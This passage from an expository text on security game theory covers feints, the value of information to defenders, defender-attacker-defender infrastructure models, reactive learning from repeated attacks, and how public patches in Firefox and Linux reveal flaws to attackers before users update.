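A guard whose final post is hidden can respond to some probes without increasing his expected loss. Suppose his orders send him to a noise at B with probability r and otherwise leave him free to choose his post. The best lottery already puts him at B one time in three, so these orders don't increase his expected loss as long as r is at most 1/3. For larger r, the attacker makes a noise at B, strikes at A and takes 2r on average. If the guard responds to half of all noises at B, he loses 1 on average, as much as a guard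 whose post is always visible.

An attacker can make a noise at a door without using any resources, so the guard has no reason to believe it. A military feint uses men and equipment that the attacker could have used elsewhere. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies created a fictitious army near Dover, with inflatable tanks and coded radio traffic, and nineteen German divisions stayed at the Pas de Calais after the landings had begun. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) cites this operation and models an attacker's choice to feint.

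In their model, the attacker divides a force of 1 between two places, one of which he values more than the other. The defender does not know which. It receives a report that names one of the places and then divides an equal force between them. The more of the attacker's force a place holds, the more likely the report is to name it. If the report is only a rough guide to where the larger force is, the attacker always sends most of his force to the place he values more and the rest to the other as a small feint. If the report is accurate, a small feint does not fool the defender, so the attacker randomises between sending everything to the place he values more and sending more than half to the other.

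The extreme case, in which the report always names the place with the larger force, shows why the defender should react only in part. Suppose that only one place matters and that the attacker's payoff is his force there minus the defender's. If the defender sends everything to the reported place, the attacker can feint by putting slightly more than half his force at the other place, and the rest gives him a lead of almost 1/2 at the place that matters. If the defender ignores the report and divides its force equally, the attacker sends everything to the place that matters and again leads by 1/2. In equilibrium, the defender sends 3/4 to the reported place and 1/4 to the other. The attacker then leads by 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 with an all-out attack and by about 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 with a feint, which is half his lead in the other two cases.

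Hendricks and McAfee also explain why the defender cannot simply ignore reports. If it did, the attacker would stop wasting resources on feints, and the reports would become worth following.

More accurate reports do not always help the defender. If the chance that the report names a place equals the share of the attacker's force there, a defender who sends everything to the reported place matches the attacker on average, and the attacker's lead is 0. As reports become more accurate than this, the attacker's lead rises again towards 1/4, because he can cause a false report with a smaller feint, one only slightly larger than the real attack.

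Reacting can also use up the defender's resources. In *A Duel Involving False Targets*, the defender has a limited number of weapons and may fire some of them at false targets. The attacker knows how many are left and can change when he attacks as they run out. The defender has to weigh the risk of ignoring a real attack against the risk of facing a later one with fewer weapons.

### When information cannot hurt

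In a zero-sum game, free information about the attack cannot raise the defender's expected loss. Without the information, the defender has a lottery that limits its expected loss to the value of the game, whatever the attacker does. With the information, it can still use that lottery and ignore what it has learned. The limit holds even if the attacker knows the defender is better informed and plans accordingly.

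The argument holds only if the defender can ignore the information and the attacker gains no new options. A guard who must run to every noise cannot ignore it. If the attacker can see the guard's final post, the attacker gains information too, so the guard can lose more than 2/3.

The benefit of information is also limited, because even a defender who sees everything can only reduce its loss from the value of the game to the maximin. In the guard game the loss falls from 2/3 to 0, but in some other games it doesn't fall at all.

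In *Resource Allocation in Two-Layered Cyber-Defense* (Atkinson and Kress, 2023), for example, an attacker has to penetrate two layers to succeed, first an outer layer that faces the internet and then an inner layer that protects sensitive files. Each side divides one unit of effort between the layers. If the attacker spends y on a layer and the defender spends x, the attacker gets through with probability αy/(αy + x), where α measures the attacker's effectiveness relative to the defender's at that layer.

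Let α be 2 at the outer layer and 1 at the inner layer. In equilibrium, both sides put 40% of their effort on the outer layer, and the attack succeeds with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. If the defender sees how the attacker has divided his effort, the defender's best reply is still to put 40% on the outer layer, so seeing the attacker's choice doesn't help. Neither side randomises in equilibrium, so the defender can work out that choice without seeing it.

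Observation helps this defender only if the attacker makes a mistake. If the attacker divides his effort equally, the defender should put 25% on the outer layer, which reduces the attacker's chance of success to 32.0%. Keeping 40% there would leave that chance at 32.5%, so most of the attacker's loss comes from his own mistake and little from the defender's ability to see it.

These results are consistent with Hendricks and McAfee's finding about accurate reports. Their game is not zero-sum, since the defender's reward does not depend directly on the size of the attacking force. The argument above also compares having a report with having none, or with having the same report plus more information. A detector that always identifies the larger force does not provide all the information that a less accurate one might, because its report is the same whether the attacker has sent 60% or 90% of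 his force to a place.

### When the two sides' interests are not opposed

Outside zero-sum games, the attacker chooses targets for his own reasons, including how he expects the defender to react. A defender known to react may therefore attract attacks that a fixed defence would have deterred.

Korzhyk and colleagues have an example with three targets in which the attacker hits two different targets and the defender has one guard.

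| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker (uncovered, covered) | 3, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Defender (uncovered, covered) | −11, −10 | −3, 0 | −3, 0 |

An attack on target 1 is a disaster for the defender, and guarding it hardly reduces the damage. Guarding target 2 or 3 prevents all the damage there.

If the defender leads, it uses the guard mainly to keep the attacker away from target 1. Suppose the guard covers target 1 with probability c₁ and each of the other two with probability (1 − c₁)/2. The attacker expects 3 − 2c₁ from target 1 and 2 − (1 − c₁) = 1 + c₁ from each of the others, so he is willing to leave target 1 alone if c₁ is at least 2/3. The best coverage is therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, with slightly more on target 1 if the defender does not want to rely on the attacker breaking a tie in its favor. The attacker hits targets 2 and 3, and the defender expects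 to lose 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 at each, for a payoff of −5.

If both sides move at once, the guard cannot deter any attack. The attacker hits two of the three targets, so he hits at least one of targets 2 and 3 with probability one half or more. Guarding that target saves the defender at least 1.5 on average, while guarding target 1 saves at most 1. The defender therefore never guards target 1, and the attacker always hits it. The attacker flips a fair coin to choose between targets 2 and 3 for his second attack, and the defender does the same to choose which of them to guard. The defender loses 11 at target 1 and an average of 1.5 at the second target attacked, for a payoff of −12.5.

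Now suppose the defender sees both attacks before placing the guard. If the attacker hits target 1 and one of the others, the defender guards the other, which saves 3 instead of 1, and the attacker gets 3 from target 1 and nothing from the other. If the attacker hits targets 2 and 3, the defender guards one of them and the attacker gets 2. The attacker therefore includes target 1, and the defender's payoff is −11.

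| | Attacker hits | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender leads | 2 and 3 | −5 | 3⅓ |
| Defender sees the attacks first | 1 and either 2 or 3 | −11 | 3 |
| Both move at once | 1 and either 2 or 3 | −12.5 | 4 |

Seeing the attacks improves the defender's payoff by 1.5 compared with moving without seeing them. But a defender who had been moving first would do worse by 6 after gaining the ability to react. That ability also reduces the attacker's payoff, from 3⅓ to 3. In a zero-sum game this would benefit the defender, but here the ability to react leads the attacker to choose the target that the defender most wants to protect.

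In the earlier game with two attacks, the defender got −2 by leading and −10 in simultaneous play. A defender who saw the attacks first would again get −10, because it would guard the same target as in simultaneous play. Following can even be worse than moving simultaneously, as it was for the stronger side in the lottery Blotto game.

The defender would do best if it could see the attacks and also commit in advance to a response. Suppose it promises to guard one of the two attacked targets whenever target 1 is among them, but only half the time when the attacker hits targets 2 and 3. The attacker then gets 3 from any pair. If the defender instead guards slightly less than half the time when targets 2 and 3 are hit, the attacker prefers that pair, and the defender gets about −6 + 1.5 = −4.5, which is better than committing first without seeing the attacks. The promise is hard to keep because,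 once the attacks on targets 2 and 3 have begun, the defender can always save 3 by sending the guard. An attacker who foresees this expects only 2 from that pair, so he goes back to target 1.

### Defending, being attacked and adapting

An electricity company can rarely stop an attack on a power line in progress, but it can reroute power afterwards. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, analyse such cases with a *defender-attacker-defender model*, which has three stages. The defender first chooses which assets to harden, subject to a budget. The attacker sees this and disables a limited number of the remaining assets. The defender then runs what is left of the system as cheaply as possible. Write w for the hardening plan, x for the attack, y for the way the defender runs the system and c(y) for the resulting cost, including the cost of unmet demand.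 The defender solves

min over w of max over x of min over y of c(y).

The available attacks depend on w, and the available ways to run the system depend on which attacks get through.

For example, suppose a town needs 10 units of oil and receives 5 through each of two pipelines, either of which could carry 8. A village needs 3 units and has one pipeline. The defender can harden one pipeline, and the attacker can then cut one of the others. The solution starts from the last stage.

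1. If the attacker cuts one of the town's pipelines, the operator raises the flow in the other to 8 and the shortage is 2. If he cuts the village's pipeline, the operator can do nothing and the shortage is 3.
2. The attacker therefore cuts the village's pipeline if he can, and one of the town's if he cannot.
3. The defender hardens the village's pipeline, which limits the shortage to 2.

If the operator could not adjust the flows, cutting one of the town's pipelines would cause a shortage of 5, and hardening a single pipeline would not prevent that shortage. The operator's ability to adapt therefore reduces the damage and determines which pipeline the defender should harden. Because the model is zero-sum, having the last move cannot hurt the defender.

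Brown and colleagues applied the model to a hypothetical power grid with 69 lines. The attacker could cut four lines, and the defender could protect eight. Without protection, the worst attack would cost $915,023 an hour in unmet demand. The best protection plan reduced this to $421,028. That plan protected only two of the four lines in the original worst attack, and the attacker's new best plan did not cut the other two.

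If a planner instead protects all four lines in the worst attack and then uses the other four protections as well as possible, the resulting cost is $538,192, 28% more than under the best plan. The worst attack on an undefended system is a poor guide to what to protect because the attacker will choose a different one once he sees the defence. Brown and colleagues criticise ranked lists of assets for a related reason: the best set of five assets to protect may have nothing in common with the best set of four. They give the example of a town that would put a single bomb-disposal truck in the centre but would place two trucks at two quite different sites.

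They also studied the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which has two storage sites. Destroying both stops all output. If the defender protects the sites and a small core of connections, an attacker has to destroy at least seven other components to reduce output by more than half, because the operator can reroute oil.

Solving all three stages at once is difficult, so the usual method works in steps. It starts with some defence, computes the worst attack on it, and adds that attack to a list. It then finds the best defence against all the listed attacks and repeats until new attacks no longer change the answer. In 2006, Brown and colleagues could solve the three-stage model only for grids of modest size. The Center for Infrastructure Defense's *Peer-Reviewed Research* lists a 2011 chapter by Alderson, Brown, Carlyle and Wood on solving these models.

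The model assumes the attacker knows exactly how the operator will respond. Brown and colleagues consider this assumption prudent, because an attacker who knows less can do no more damage to the same defence. The assumption about how many assets the attacker can disable is less cautious, since a stronger attacker could do more damage than the model predicts. They therefore recommend solving the model for several levels of attacking strength.

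### Dividing a budget between prevention and recovery

A defender usually has to pay for repair crews and backup systems before an attack, with money that could have gone to prevention. In *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests*, Paarporn and Xu ask how a defender with budget X should divide it between preventive and reactive defense when facing an attacker with budget Y.

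Their targets are computers in a network. If the defender spends x on prevention at a computer and the attacker spends y there, the attack succeeds with probability y/(y + x), as under the proportional rule. A compromised computer then takes a random time to recover, which averages

1 + ε/(δ + z).

Here z is the defender's spending on recovery at that computer, δ is the computer's existing recovery capacity, and ε sets how much a lack of capacity slows recovery. The defender tries to minimise the total expected time that its computers spend compromised, with each computer weighted by its importance. The attacker tries to maximise the same total, so the game is zero-sum.

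In equilibrium, both sides spend more on computers that are important or slow to recover, in the same proportions. If the defender spends R on recovery in total, each attack therefore succeeds with probability Y/(Y + X − R). More recovery spending shortens each outage but makes outages more likely. For a single computer, the best amount is

R = √(ε² + ε(δ + X + Y)) − (ε + δ),

as long as this lies between 0 and X. The defender should spend everything on prevention if

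Y ≤ δ(δ + ε)/ε − X,

and everything on recovery if

Y ≥ (δ + X)(δ + X + ε)/ε.

With several computers, the solution has the same form, but the constants depend on which computers receive recovery spending.

Suppose X, δ and ε are all 1. The defender should spend everything on prevention if the attacker's budget is at most 1 and everything on recovery if it is at least 6. If the attacker's budget is 3, the defender should put 45% of its own into recovery. Compared with spending everything on prevention, this raises the attacker's chance of success from 75% to 84% but cuts the average recovery time from 2 to 1.69, so the expected time spent compromised falls from 1.50 to 1.43. Spending everything on recovery would also give 1.50, so the best division here improves on either extreme by only about 5%.

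The first condition implies that a defender facing a very weak attacker should rely on prevention alone only if the computer already has enough recovery capacity. If δ is 0, the right-hand side is negative, and the defender should always spend something on recovery. In an example with three computers, Paarporn and Xu found that about a quarter of the budget should go to recovery even when the attacker has almost no resources. The defender minimizes the chance of a breach multiplied by the recovery time, so a 10% reduction in either helps equally, however unlikely a breach may be.

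Paarporn and Xu assume that the defender cannot see which computers have been compromised, so it has to assign recovery resources to each computer in advance. Some of these resources end up at computers that the attacker failed to compromise. A defender who could see the damage and move its recovery resources would do at least as well with the same budget, because the game is zero-sum and it could always leave the resources where they were. The case for spending on recovery may therefore be stronger for such a defender than these formulas imply.

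### What the attacker learns from a probe

A probe can also inform the attacker. In the guard game, one look at target B is enough to reveal where the guard is. Suppose that the attacker gets such a look with probability s, and that the defender does not know whether he has had one. If the guard stands at A with probability p, an attacker who has looked takes an average of 2 − p. One who has not looked takes p from an attack on B, which is his best choice if p is at least 2/3. The defender's expected loss is then

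s(2 − p) + (1 − s)p.

If s is below one half, the defender should keep p at 2/3, and the loss is (2/3)(1 + s). If s is above one half, the defender should stop randomizing and leave the guard at A, and the loss is 1.

A defender who notices the probe can do better by choosing the guard's post at random again. The attacker's information is then out of date, and the loss returns to 2/3. This works even though the probe does not commit the attacker to a door, because the new post does not depend on which door he looked behind. It fails if the attacker can look again before he strikes. A defender who relies on walls and fences cannot move them in response to a probe.

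The paired lottery from the Blotto game with ten targets doubles what an attacker gains from inspecting one target before he allocates his resources, compared with independent amounts on each target. The defender puts 2 units on each pair, and an attacker with 5 units who sees nothing wins 2.5 targets on average. If he inspects one target, he also learns what its partner holds and can win both for 2 units in total. His other 3 units win 1.5 of the remaining targets on average, which raises his total to 3.5. If the amounts on different targets were independent, as a General Lotto budget allows, he would learn about only one target and gain half a target on average.

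The advantage of a hidden defence can also disappear once attackers have run into it. Brown and colleagues modelled infiltrators crossing the border near Yuma, Arizona, who choose the route with the lowest chance of detection by the defences they know about. Without improvements, the probability of detection was 0.04. Adding two visible checkpoints, along with visible road patrols, sensors and a helicopter, raised it only to 0.11, because infiltrators could plan their route around them. A hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks on the route through downtown Yuma raised it to 0.6. Brown and colleagues consider the absolute figures of doubtful value but the comparison between them plausible. They expect infiltrators to learn about the hidden defences over repeated crossings, and the defender may then have to place its hidden sensors at random.

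## Learning from repeated attacks

After hundreds of attacks, a defender has a record to work from, while one reacting to a single probe has to guess what the attacker will do next. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) asked how well a company would do if it spent money only on weaknesses that attackers had already used.

### A budget that follows the attacks

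Their model represents a company's systems as an *attack graph*. Its points are states the attacker can bring about, such as control of a web server, and its edges are the steps between states. An attack is a path that starts outside the company, and the attacker collects a reward at each point he reaches. The defender divides a budget B over the edges. If it puts d(e) on edge e, the attacker's cost of using that edge is d(e)/w(e), where w(e), the edge's *attack surface*, measures how hard the edge is to defend. Defence raises the cost of an attack but never blocks it. Barth and colleagues therefore judge a defence by the attacker's *return on attack*, his total reward divided by his total cost, and assume that he will go elsewhere if this return is low enough.

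In one of Barth and colleagues' examples, an attacker must take a web server, with a reward of 1 and an attack surface of 1, before he can reach a database with a reward of 9 and an attack surface of 1/9. A defender with a budget of 2 does best to allocate 1 to each step. The attacker then spends 1 to earn 1 if he takes only the web server, or 10 to earn 10 if he takes both, so his return (reward divided by cost) is 1 either way. If the defender put the whole budget on the web server, the attacker could take both for a cost of 2, a return of 5. If the defender put it all on the database, the attacker could take the web server at no cost.

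The game repeats in rounds. In each round, the defender sets its allocation, the attacker sees it and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which edges the attacker used and how large their attack surfaces are. The defender doesn't know the rewards, and it doesn't know that an edge exists until the attacker uses it, so the first attack on any edge meets no defence there. After each attack, the defender updates its allocation as follows.

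1. It counts the attacks so far on each known edge, n(e).
2. It computes a multiplier m = 1 + √(2 ln k/(t + 1)), where k is the number of known edges and t is the number of attacks so far.
3. It gives each known edge the weight m^(n(e)/w(e)).
4. It divides the budget among the known edges in proportion to their weights.

The defender gives more of the budget to edges that attackers use often, especially if those edges are easy to defend. The multiplier falls towards 1 as attacks accumulate, so each new attack moves less of the budget than the one before.

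Suppose an attacker can reach a customer database through either the web server or the staff email system. Each route has an attack surface of 1, the database is worth 1 to him each time he reaches it, and the defender's budget is 1.

In round 1 the defender knows of no weakness and spends nothing. The attacker comes in through the web server for free, and the defender then puts its whole budget there. In round 2 the attacker sees this and uses the email system, again for free. Each route has now been attacked once, so the weights are equal and the defender puts 1/2 on each. In round 3 the attacker returns to the web server and pays 1/2. The web server has now been attacked twice and email once, and the multiplier is 1 + √(2 ln 2/4) = 1.59. The weights are 1.59² = 2.52 for the web server and 1.59 for email, so the web server gets 61% of the budget in round 4.

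### Why overreacting is costly

An attacker who always takes the less defended of two routes will keep alternating between them. The following table compares four defenders over 100 rounds of such attacks.

| Defender | Total cost to the attacker | Budget moved between routes |
|---|---|---|
| Puts everything on the route attacked last | 0 | 98 |
| Puts everything on the route attacked most often, or half on each if tied | 24.5 | 49 |
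| Uses Barth and colleagues' rule | 46.8 | 4.8 |
| Keeps half on each route throughout | 50 | 0 |

The first defender always protects the route that the attacker has just left, so the attacker never meets any defense. The second uses the whole record of attacks but still moves the whole budget from one route to another when a single attack breaks a tie. Under Barth and colleagues' rule, such an attack moves 11% of the budget in round 4 but less than 3% in round 100, so the attacker gains little by switching routes.

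The last column matters because Barth and colleagues assume that the defender can move its budget without penalty. That is roughly true of staff who can switch from firewall rules to database access, but not of equipment the company has already bought. If there were a penalty for moving the budget, the two defenders who overreact would lose the most.

### How close the reactive defender comes

A defender's *regret* is the difference between its total result and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In the example, the reactive defender's regret is 50 − 46.8 = 3.2. The *competitive ratio* is the attacker's return against the reactive defender divided by its return against the fixed one. Over 100 rounds, these returns are 100/46.8 = 2.14 and 100/50 = 2, so the ratio is 1.07.

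Barth and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, the competitive ratio with the best fixed proactive defence is at most 1 + ε once the game has lasted long enough. Their introduction mentions a number of rounds on the order of 1/ε, but the theorem itself requires on the order of 1/ε². Specifically, the number of rounds T must be at least

(9.2 · (1 + 1/ε) · W)² · ln |E|,

where |E| is the number of edges and W is the sum of the attack surfaces of the edges that leave the starting point. For the example with two routes and ε = 0.1, this is about 28,000 rounds. The alternating attacker's ratio fell below 1.1 within 100, so the formula can be very cautious.

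However, no reactive rule can avoid the dependence on 1/ε². Suppose the attacker chooses between two routes by tossing a coin. Past attacks then don't help predict the next one, so any defender with a budget of 1 imposes an average cost of at most 1/2 per round, or 50 over 100 rounds. But the route the attacker happens to use more will be attacked about 54 times on average, and a defender who had put the whole budget there from the start would have imposed a cost of 54. After 10,000 rounds the figures are 5,000 and about 5,040. The gap has shrunk from 8% to 0.8%, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

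The theorem holds for every sequence of attacks, even if the attacker knows the rule and sees each allocation. It also assumes that the fixed defender has full knowledge, including the whole graph and all the rewards. Real planners know less, and Barth and colleagues show that a reactive defender can then do much better than a proactive one. Suppose ten systems look equally attractive but only one contains anything the attacker wants. A planner who can't tell which system that is divides the budget equally, while a reactive defender finds out from the attacks. The equal division gives the attacker ten times the return they would get if the planner had known.

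A planner can also misjudge what the attacker is trying to maximise. Suppose two routes are worth 1 and 10 to the attacker, each has an attack surface of 1, and the defence budget is 9. If he wants the largest profit, the best defence puts all 9 on the second route, which leaves him a profit of 1 on either. If he wants the highest return on cost, that defence is disastrous because he can attack the first route at no cost. Dividing the budget in proportion to the rewards would have limited his return to about 1.2. The defender can use the same reactive rule in both cases without assuming anything about the attacker's motives.

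Learning from repeated attacks requires detecting them. If the company in the earlier example never detected break-ins through email, it would keep its whole budget on the web server, and the attacker could use email unopposed in every round.

### A benchmark that leaves out deterrence

The competitive ratio compares two defenders who face the same attacks, so the attacker's rewards are the same and cancel out, leaving only the ratio of his costs. The ratio does not account for the defender's losses or the possibility that a different defence would have attracted different attacks.

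That possibility matters when the two sides' interests are not directly opposed. In Korzhyk and colleagues' game with one guard and two attacks, the defender got −5 by committing to guard target 1 most of the time, which kept the attacker away from it. A defender might instead learn from an attacker who always hits target 1 and alternates between the other two. Against those attacks, no fixed allocation does better than guarding target 2 or 3, which averages −12.5. A defender who does this has no regret but loses two and a half times as much as it would by committing first.

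In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a repeated security game in which the defender is the leader in each round. The number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits can change arbitrarily between rounds. They measure regret against a more demanding benchmark, the best fixed lottery evaluated on the attacks it would have drawn. By this standard, the defender who got −12.5 has a regret of 7.5 per round.

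Chen and colleagues found that a carefully chosen sequence of attackers can keep misleading a defender who always chooses the best lottery against past attackers, because that defender is predictable. The defender's regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Adding random noise to the record before each choice prevents this and limits expected regret to the order of √T. When a single attacker of one known type hits one or two targets, and each attack changes the defender's payoff by at most 2, their bound on the average regret after 10,000 rounds is about 0.14 per round. A different algorithm achieves the same √T growth when the defender sees only how many attacks each target received, and no algorithm can improve on that rate.

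Barth and colleagues' rule needs no randomness, because moving a little of the budget changes the attacker's cost only a little. In Chen and colleagues' game, however, a tiny change in coverage can send every attacker to a different target. Chen and colleagues' results support learning as a way to find a good commitment, but unlike Barth and colleagues, they assume that the defender already knows what each type of attacker wants.

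Some learning methods give no such protection. In *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025) simulated a defender who uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. The defender treats the attacker as part of the environment. The attacker knows the method and sees both sides' actions, so he can calculate the defender's estimates at every step and plan how his attacks will change them. This attacker significantly outperformed the defender in a network of three linked assets. Arslantas and colleagues also cite earlier work in which sophisticated opponents exploited learners with no-regret guarantees, so such guarantees alone do not prevent an attacker from controlling what the defender learns.

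### Waiting for the weakest link

In Barth and colleagues' model, the defender always spends its full budget and decides only where to spend it. A company can also save money by leaving a weakness alone until someone exploits it. Böhme and Moore (2010) study this choice in their *iterated weakest link* model. A defender faces n possible attacks and can buy a separate defence against each. It knows what the defences cost but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows his own costs exactly. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack that the defender has not blocked, or does not attack if none would be profitable. The defender can then block the attack he used.

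In Böhme and Moore's main example, the asset is worth $1 million, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000, and there are 25 possible attacks. The defender expects the cheapest to cost the attacker $15,000 and each of the others to cost $1,000 more than the one before. The table compares a defender who can invest only once with one who can add defences later. The return is the net benefit of security spending as a percentage of that spending.

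| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, one chance | Rounds with an attack | Return | Initial defences, can add later | Rounds with an attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Level 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| Level 4 | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Level 8 | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

Without uncertainty, waiting has no value, because the defender already knows which attacks to block. When uncertainty is low, a defender who has only one chance to invest buys an extra defence as a precaution. When uncertainty is high, it buys no defences, because a single cheap attack that it failed to block would make the rest of its spending useless. A defender who can add defences later starts with fewer and learns from attacks what it missed. It suffers more attacks at level 1 than the defender with one chance,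 but it wastes less money.

Waiting to see whether a weakness is attacked can cost less than defending it from the start. The 51.5% return implies that a defence costs about $1,500 a round, since eleven defences at that price prevent a $25,000 loss for $16,500. Suppose the defender is unsure whether one remaining weakness is worth attacking, and the system will be in use for 25 rounds. Defending the weakness from the start costs $37,500. If the defender waits and the weakness is worth attacking, the defender loses $25,000 in the first round and then pays for 24 rounds of defence, a total of $61,000. If the weakness is not worth attacking, waiting costs nothing. The defender should therefore wait if it estimates the probability of a profitable attack at below 37,500/61,000, or about 61%. At a probability of 30%, waiting costs $18,300 on average, less than half as much as defending from the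 start.

This assumes that the repair works. Suppose instead that a repair can fail, that the attacker strikes again whenever it does, and that a defence built in advance always works. At a probability of 30%, waiting is still cheaper if each repair has more than about a 28% chance of working. But Böhme and Moore found that when defences require a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them before any attack.

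Payment card fraud in the UK illustrates both the reason for waiting and the losses it can lead to. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as they had expected. Criminals then moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present, where losses rose far above the banks' forecasts. Many banks responded with devices that check PINs for online transactions. Böhme and Moore regard some breaches as the unavoidable result of a sensible strategy, but their model counts only the defender's own costs. If a breach also harms customers or other companies, a defender may wait even when acting sooner would be better for the public.

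A company can also reduce the uncertainty that makes waiting attractive. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds an earlier stage to the model in which the developer pays for more secure software engineering before release. This spending reduces the defender's uncertainty about its weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive. In Böhme and Moore's example, a defender who can add defences later earns a return of 35.2% at uncertainty level 4 and 52.8% at level 1, so better information is worth paying for even when the defender can react.

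### When the first loss is irreversible

Barth and colleagues say their approach does not suit catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no next round in which to use what it learned. For the remaining weakness in the calculation above, suppose the probability of a profitable attack is still 30%, but the first attack destroys the $1 million asset. Waiting then costs 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $300,000 on average, compared with $37,500 for defending from the start. Waiting would be better only if the probability were below 3.75%. Even if only 7% of successful attacks destroy the asset and the rest cost $25,000, waiting costs slightly more than defending.

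The competitive ratio would be the same in all these cases because the losses cancel out. Low regret does not guarantee safety either, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Most methods with regret guarantees assume that the learner can recover from every mistake, and they rely on trying nearly everything. Plaut and colleagues instead treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the learner's overall chance of survival is the product of the payoffs, not their sum.

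Suppose a learner's choices add 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe in each of T = 10,000 rounds, while the best policy carries no risk. Its total regret is 100, or √T, which would be an excellent result in an ordinary repeated game. But its chance of surviving every round is 0.99^10,000, which is practically zero. To have a 99% chance of survival, it must keep its total extra risk to about 0.01. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires total regret to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows, so a learner that will face more rounds must take less risk in each.

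Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or face near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophic risk, the learner can ask less and less often while its regret approaches zero. Outside security testers could play part of the mentor's role for a company, because they can find a weakness without exploiting it.

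*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives a cautious algorithm for a learner without a mentor, with regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The guarantee requires the situations the learner faces to come from a fixed probability distribution. An attacker who looks for cases the defender has not yet learned to handle would violate that condition.

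## Software patching and the information in a fix

In the models of repeated attack, a company was protected as soon as it repaired a weakness. But a software developer's repair protects customers only after they install it, and attackers can study it in the meantime. In this section, a *patch* is a change to a program's code that removes a flaw, whether the developer learned of the flaw from an attack or a researcher's report.

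### From discovery to installation

What each side can see changes several times during the life of a flaw, so no single model fits all of it.

| Step | Who knows about the flaw | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides search for flaws | Nobody yet | Race under the proportional rule |
| An attacker uses the flaw secretly | The attacker | Hidden takeovers (FlipIt, below) |
| The developer notices an attack | Both sides | Reply to a probe |
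| A researcher reports the flaw privately | The researcher and the developer | Simultaneous game, since the attacker sees nothing |
| The patch appears in public code | Anyone who recognises it | Visible leader, but with no protection yet |
| The developer releases the patch | Everyone | Visible leader, with protection for those who install it |

The developer becomes a Stackelberg leader by releasing a patch. Anyone can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was, and attackers can then look for customers who have not installed the patch.

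Suppose 1,000 customers use a program with a flaw that no attacker has found. If the developer releases a patch, attackers learn about the flaw from it while 300 customers have yet to install it. If the developer keeps quiet, all 1,000 customers are exposed with probability p, the chance that attackers find the flaw on their own. Releasing the patch exposes fewer customers on average if p is above 0.3 or, more generally, above the share of customers who will install the patch too late.

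If attackers are already using the flaw against everyone, p is 1 and releasing the patch clearly helps. The decision is harder if a spy agency is using the flaw against a handful of targets, because the release may lead many more attackers to try it on the 300 customers who are slowest to install the patch.

### The Firefox study

Open-source projects develop their code in public, so attackers may see a patch before users can install it. Barth, Li and colleagues (2011) measured this problem in Firefox 3 in *How Open Should Open Source Be?*. Firefox's developers put each security patch into a public code repository for testing and sent it to users with a later update. Over about a year, the repository received 125 security patches and 14,416 others, and the usual assumption was that attackers would not find the security patches among the rest.

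Patch descriptions often gave the number of a bug report, and Mozilla, which runs the Firefox project, hid reports about security flaws from the public. A patch that referred to a hidden report was therefore almost certainly a security patch. Barth and colleagues simulated an attacker who checked for such patches every day, and found that the attacker could have identified one on 260 of 300 days, and on 219 of 232 days for Firefox 3.5.

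Mozilla had already begun to obscure its patch descriptions, so Barth and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not use them. They trained a standard machine-learning program on other information about each patch, such as its author, its size and the part of the browser it changed. For each day of the simulation, the program learned from patches that Mozilla had announced as security fixes and then ranked the newer ones. It was poor at judging whether a given patch concerned security, but an attacker needs only one security patch near the top of the list. Over eight months, the top-ranked patch was a security patch 34% of the time.

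An attacker who discovers a flaw d days before the next security update adds d days to the *window of vulnerability*, the time during which he can use a flaw against people who have no defence. The table shows how many days he would have added by examining one or two patches a day.

| | Ranked by the program | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 3, one a day | 89 | 47 |
| Firefox 3, two a day | 148 | 82 |
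| Firefox 3.5, one a day | 97 | 25 |
| Firefox 3.5, two a day | 113 | 44 |

The 148 days make up almost two-thirds of the 229-day period. Barth and colleagues estimated that users who updated reasonably promptly took 3.4 days on average to install a released update. The early visibility of patches made the total window 6.4 times as long as it would have been with that delay alone.

Hiding more information about each patch would not have solved the problem. Removing the author's name, the most useful clue, shortened the added window by only eight days on average. An attacker with no clues could do as well by examining about seven patches a day as the program did with two.

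These results assume that the attacker recognises a security patch when he examines one. If he failed to recognise the first one he examined each day, he would have to examine about 12 patches a day instead of two to gain as much time. Barth and colleagues also did not measure how hard it is to turn a patch into an attack, so the added days are an upper limit on the time he could use.

One recommendation is to keep security patches in a private copy of the code until release day, so that customers can protect themselves as soon as attackers can see the fix. But fewer people then test the patch. A project can recruit more trusted testers, but that makes it easier for an attacker to become one.

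A case from May 2026 shows that the problem persists. According to The Record, researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a flaw in the Linux operating system on April 30. The people who knew about it had agreed to keep it secret until May 12. On May 7, a developer who had not heard of this agreement published the flaw. He told iTnews that he had noticed it in a public code change (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). Kim then published his own account, although no complete set of patches was ready.

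### Who moves first in practice

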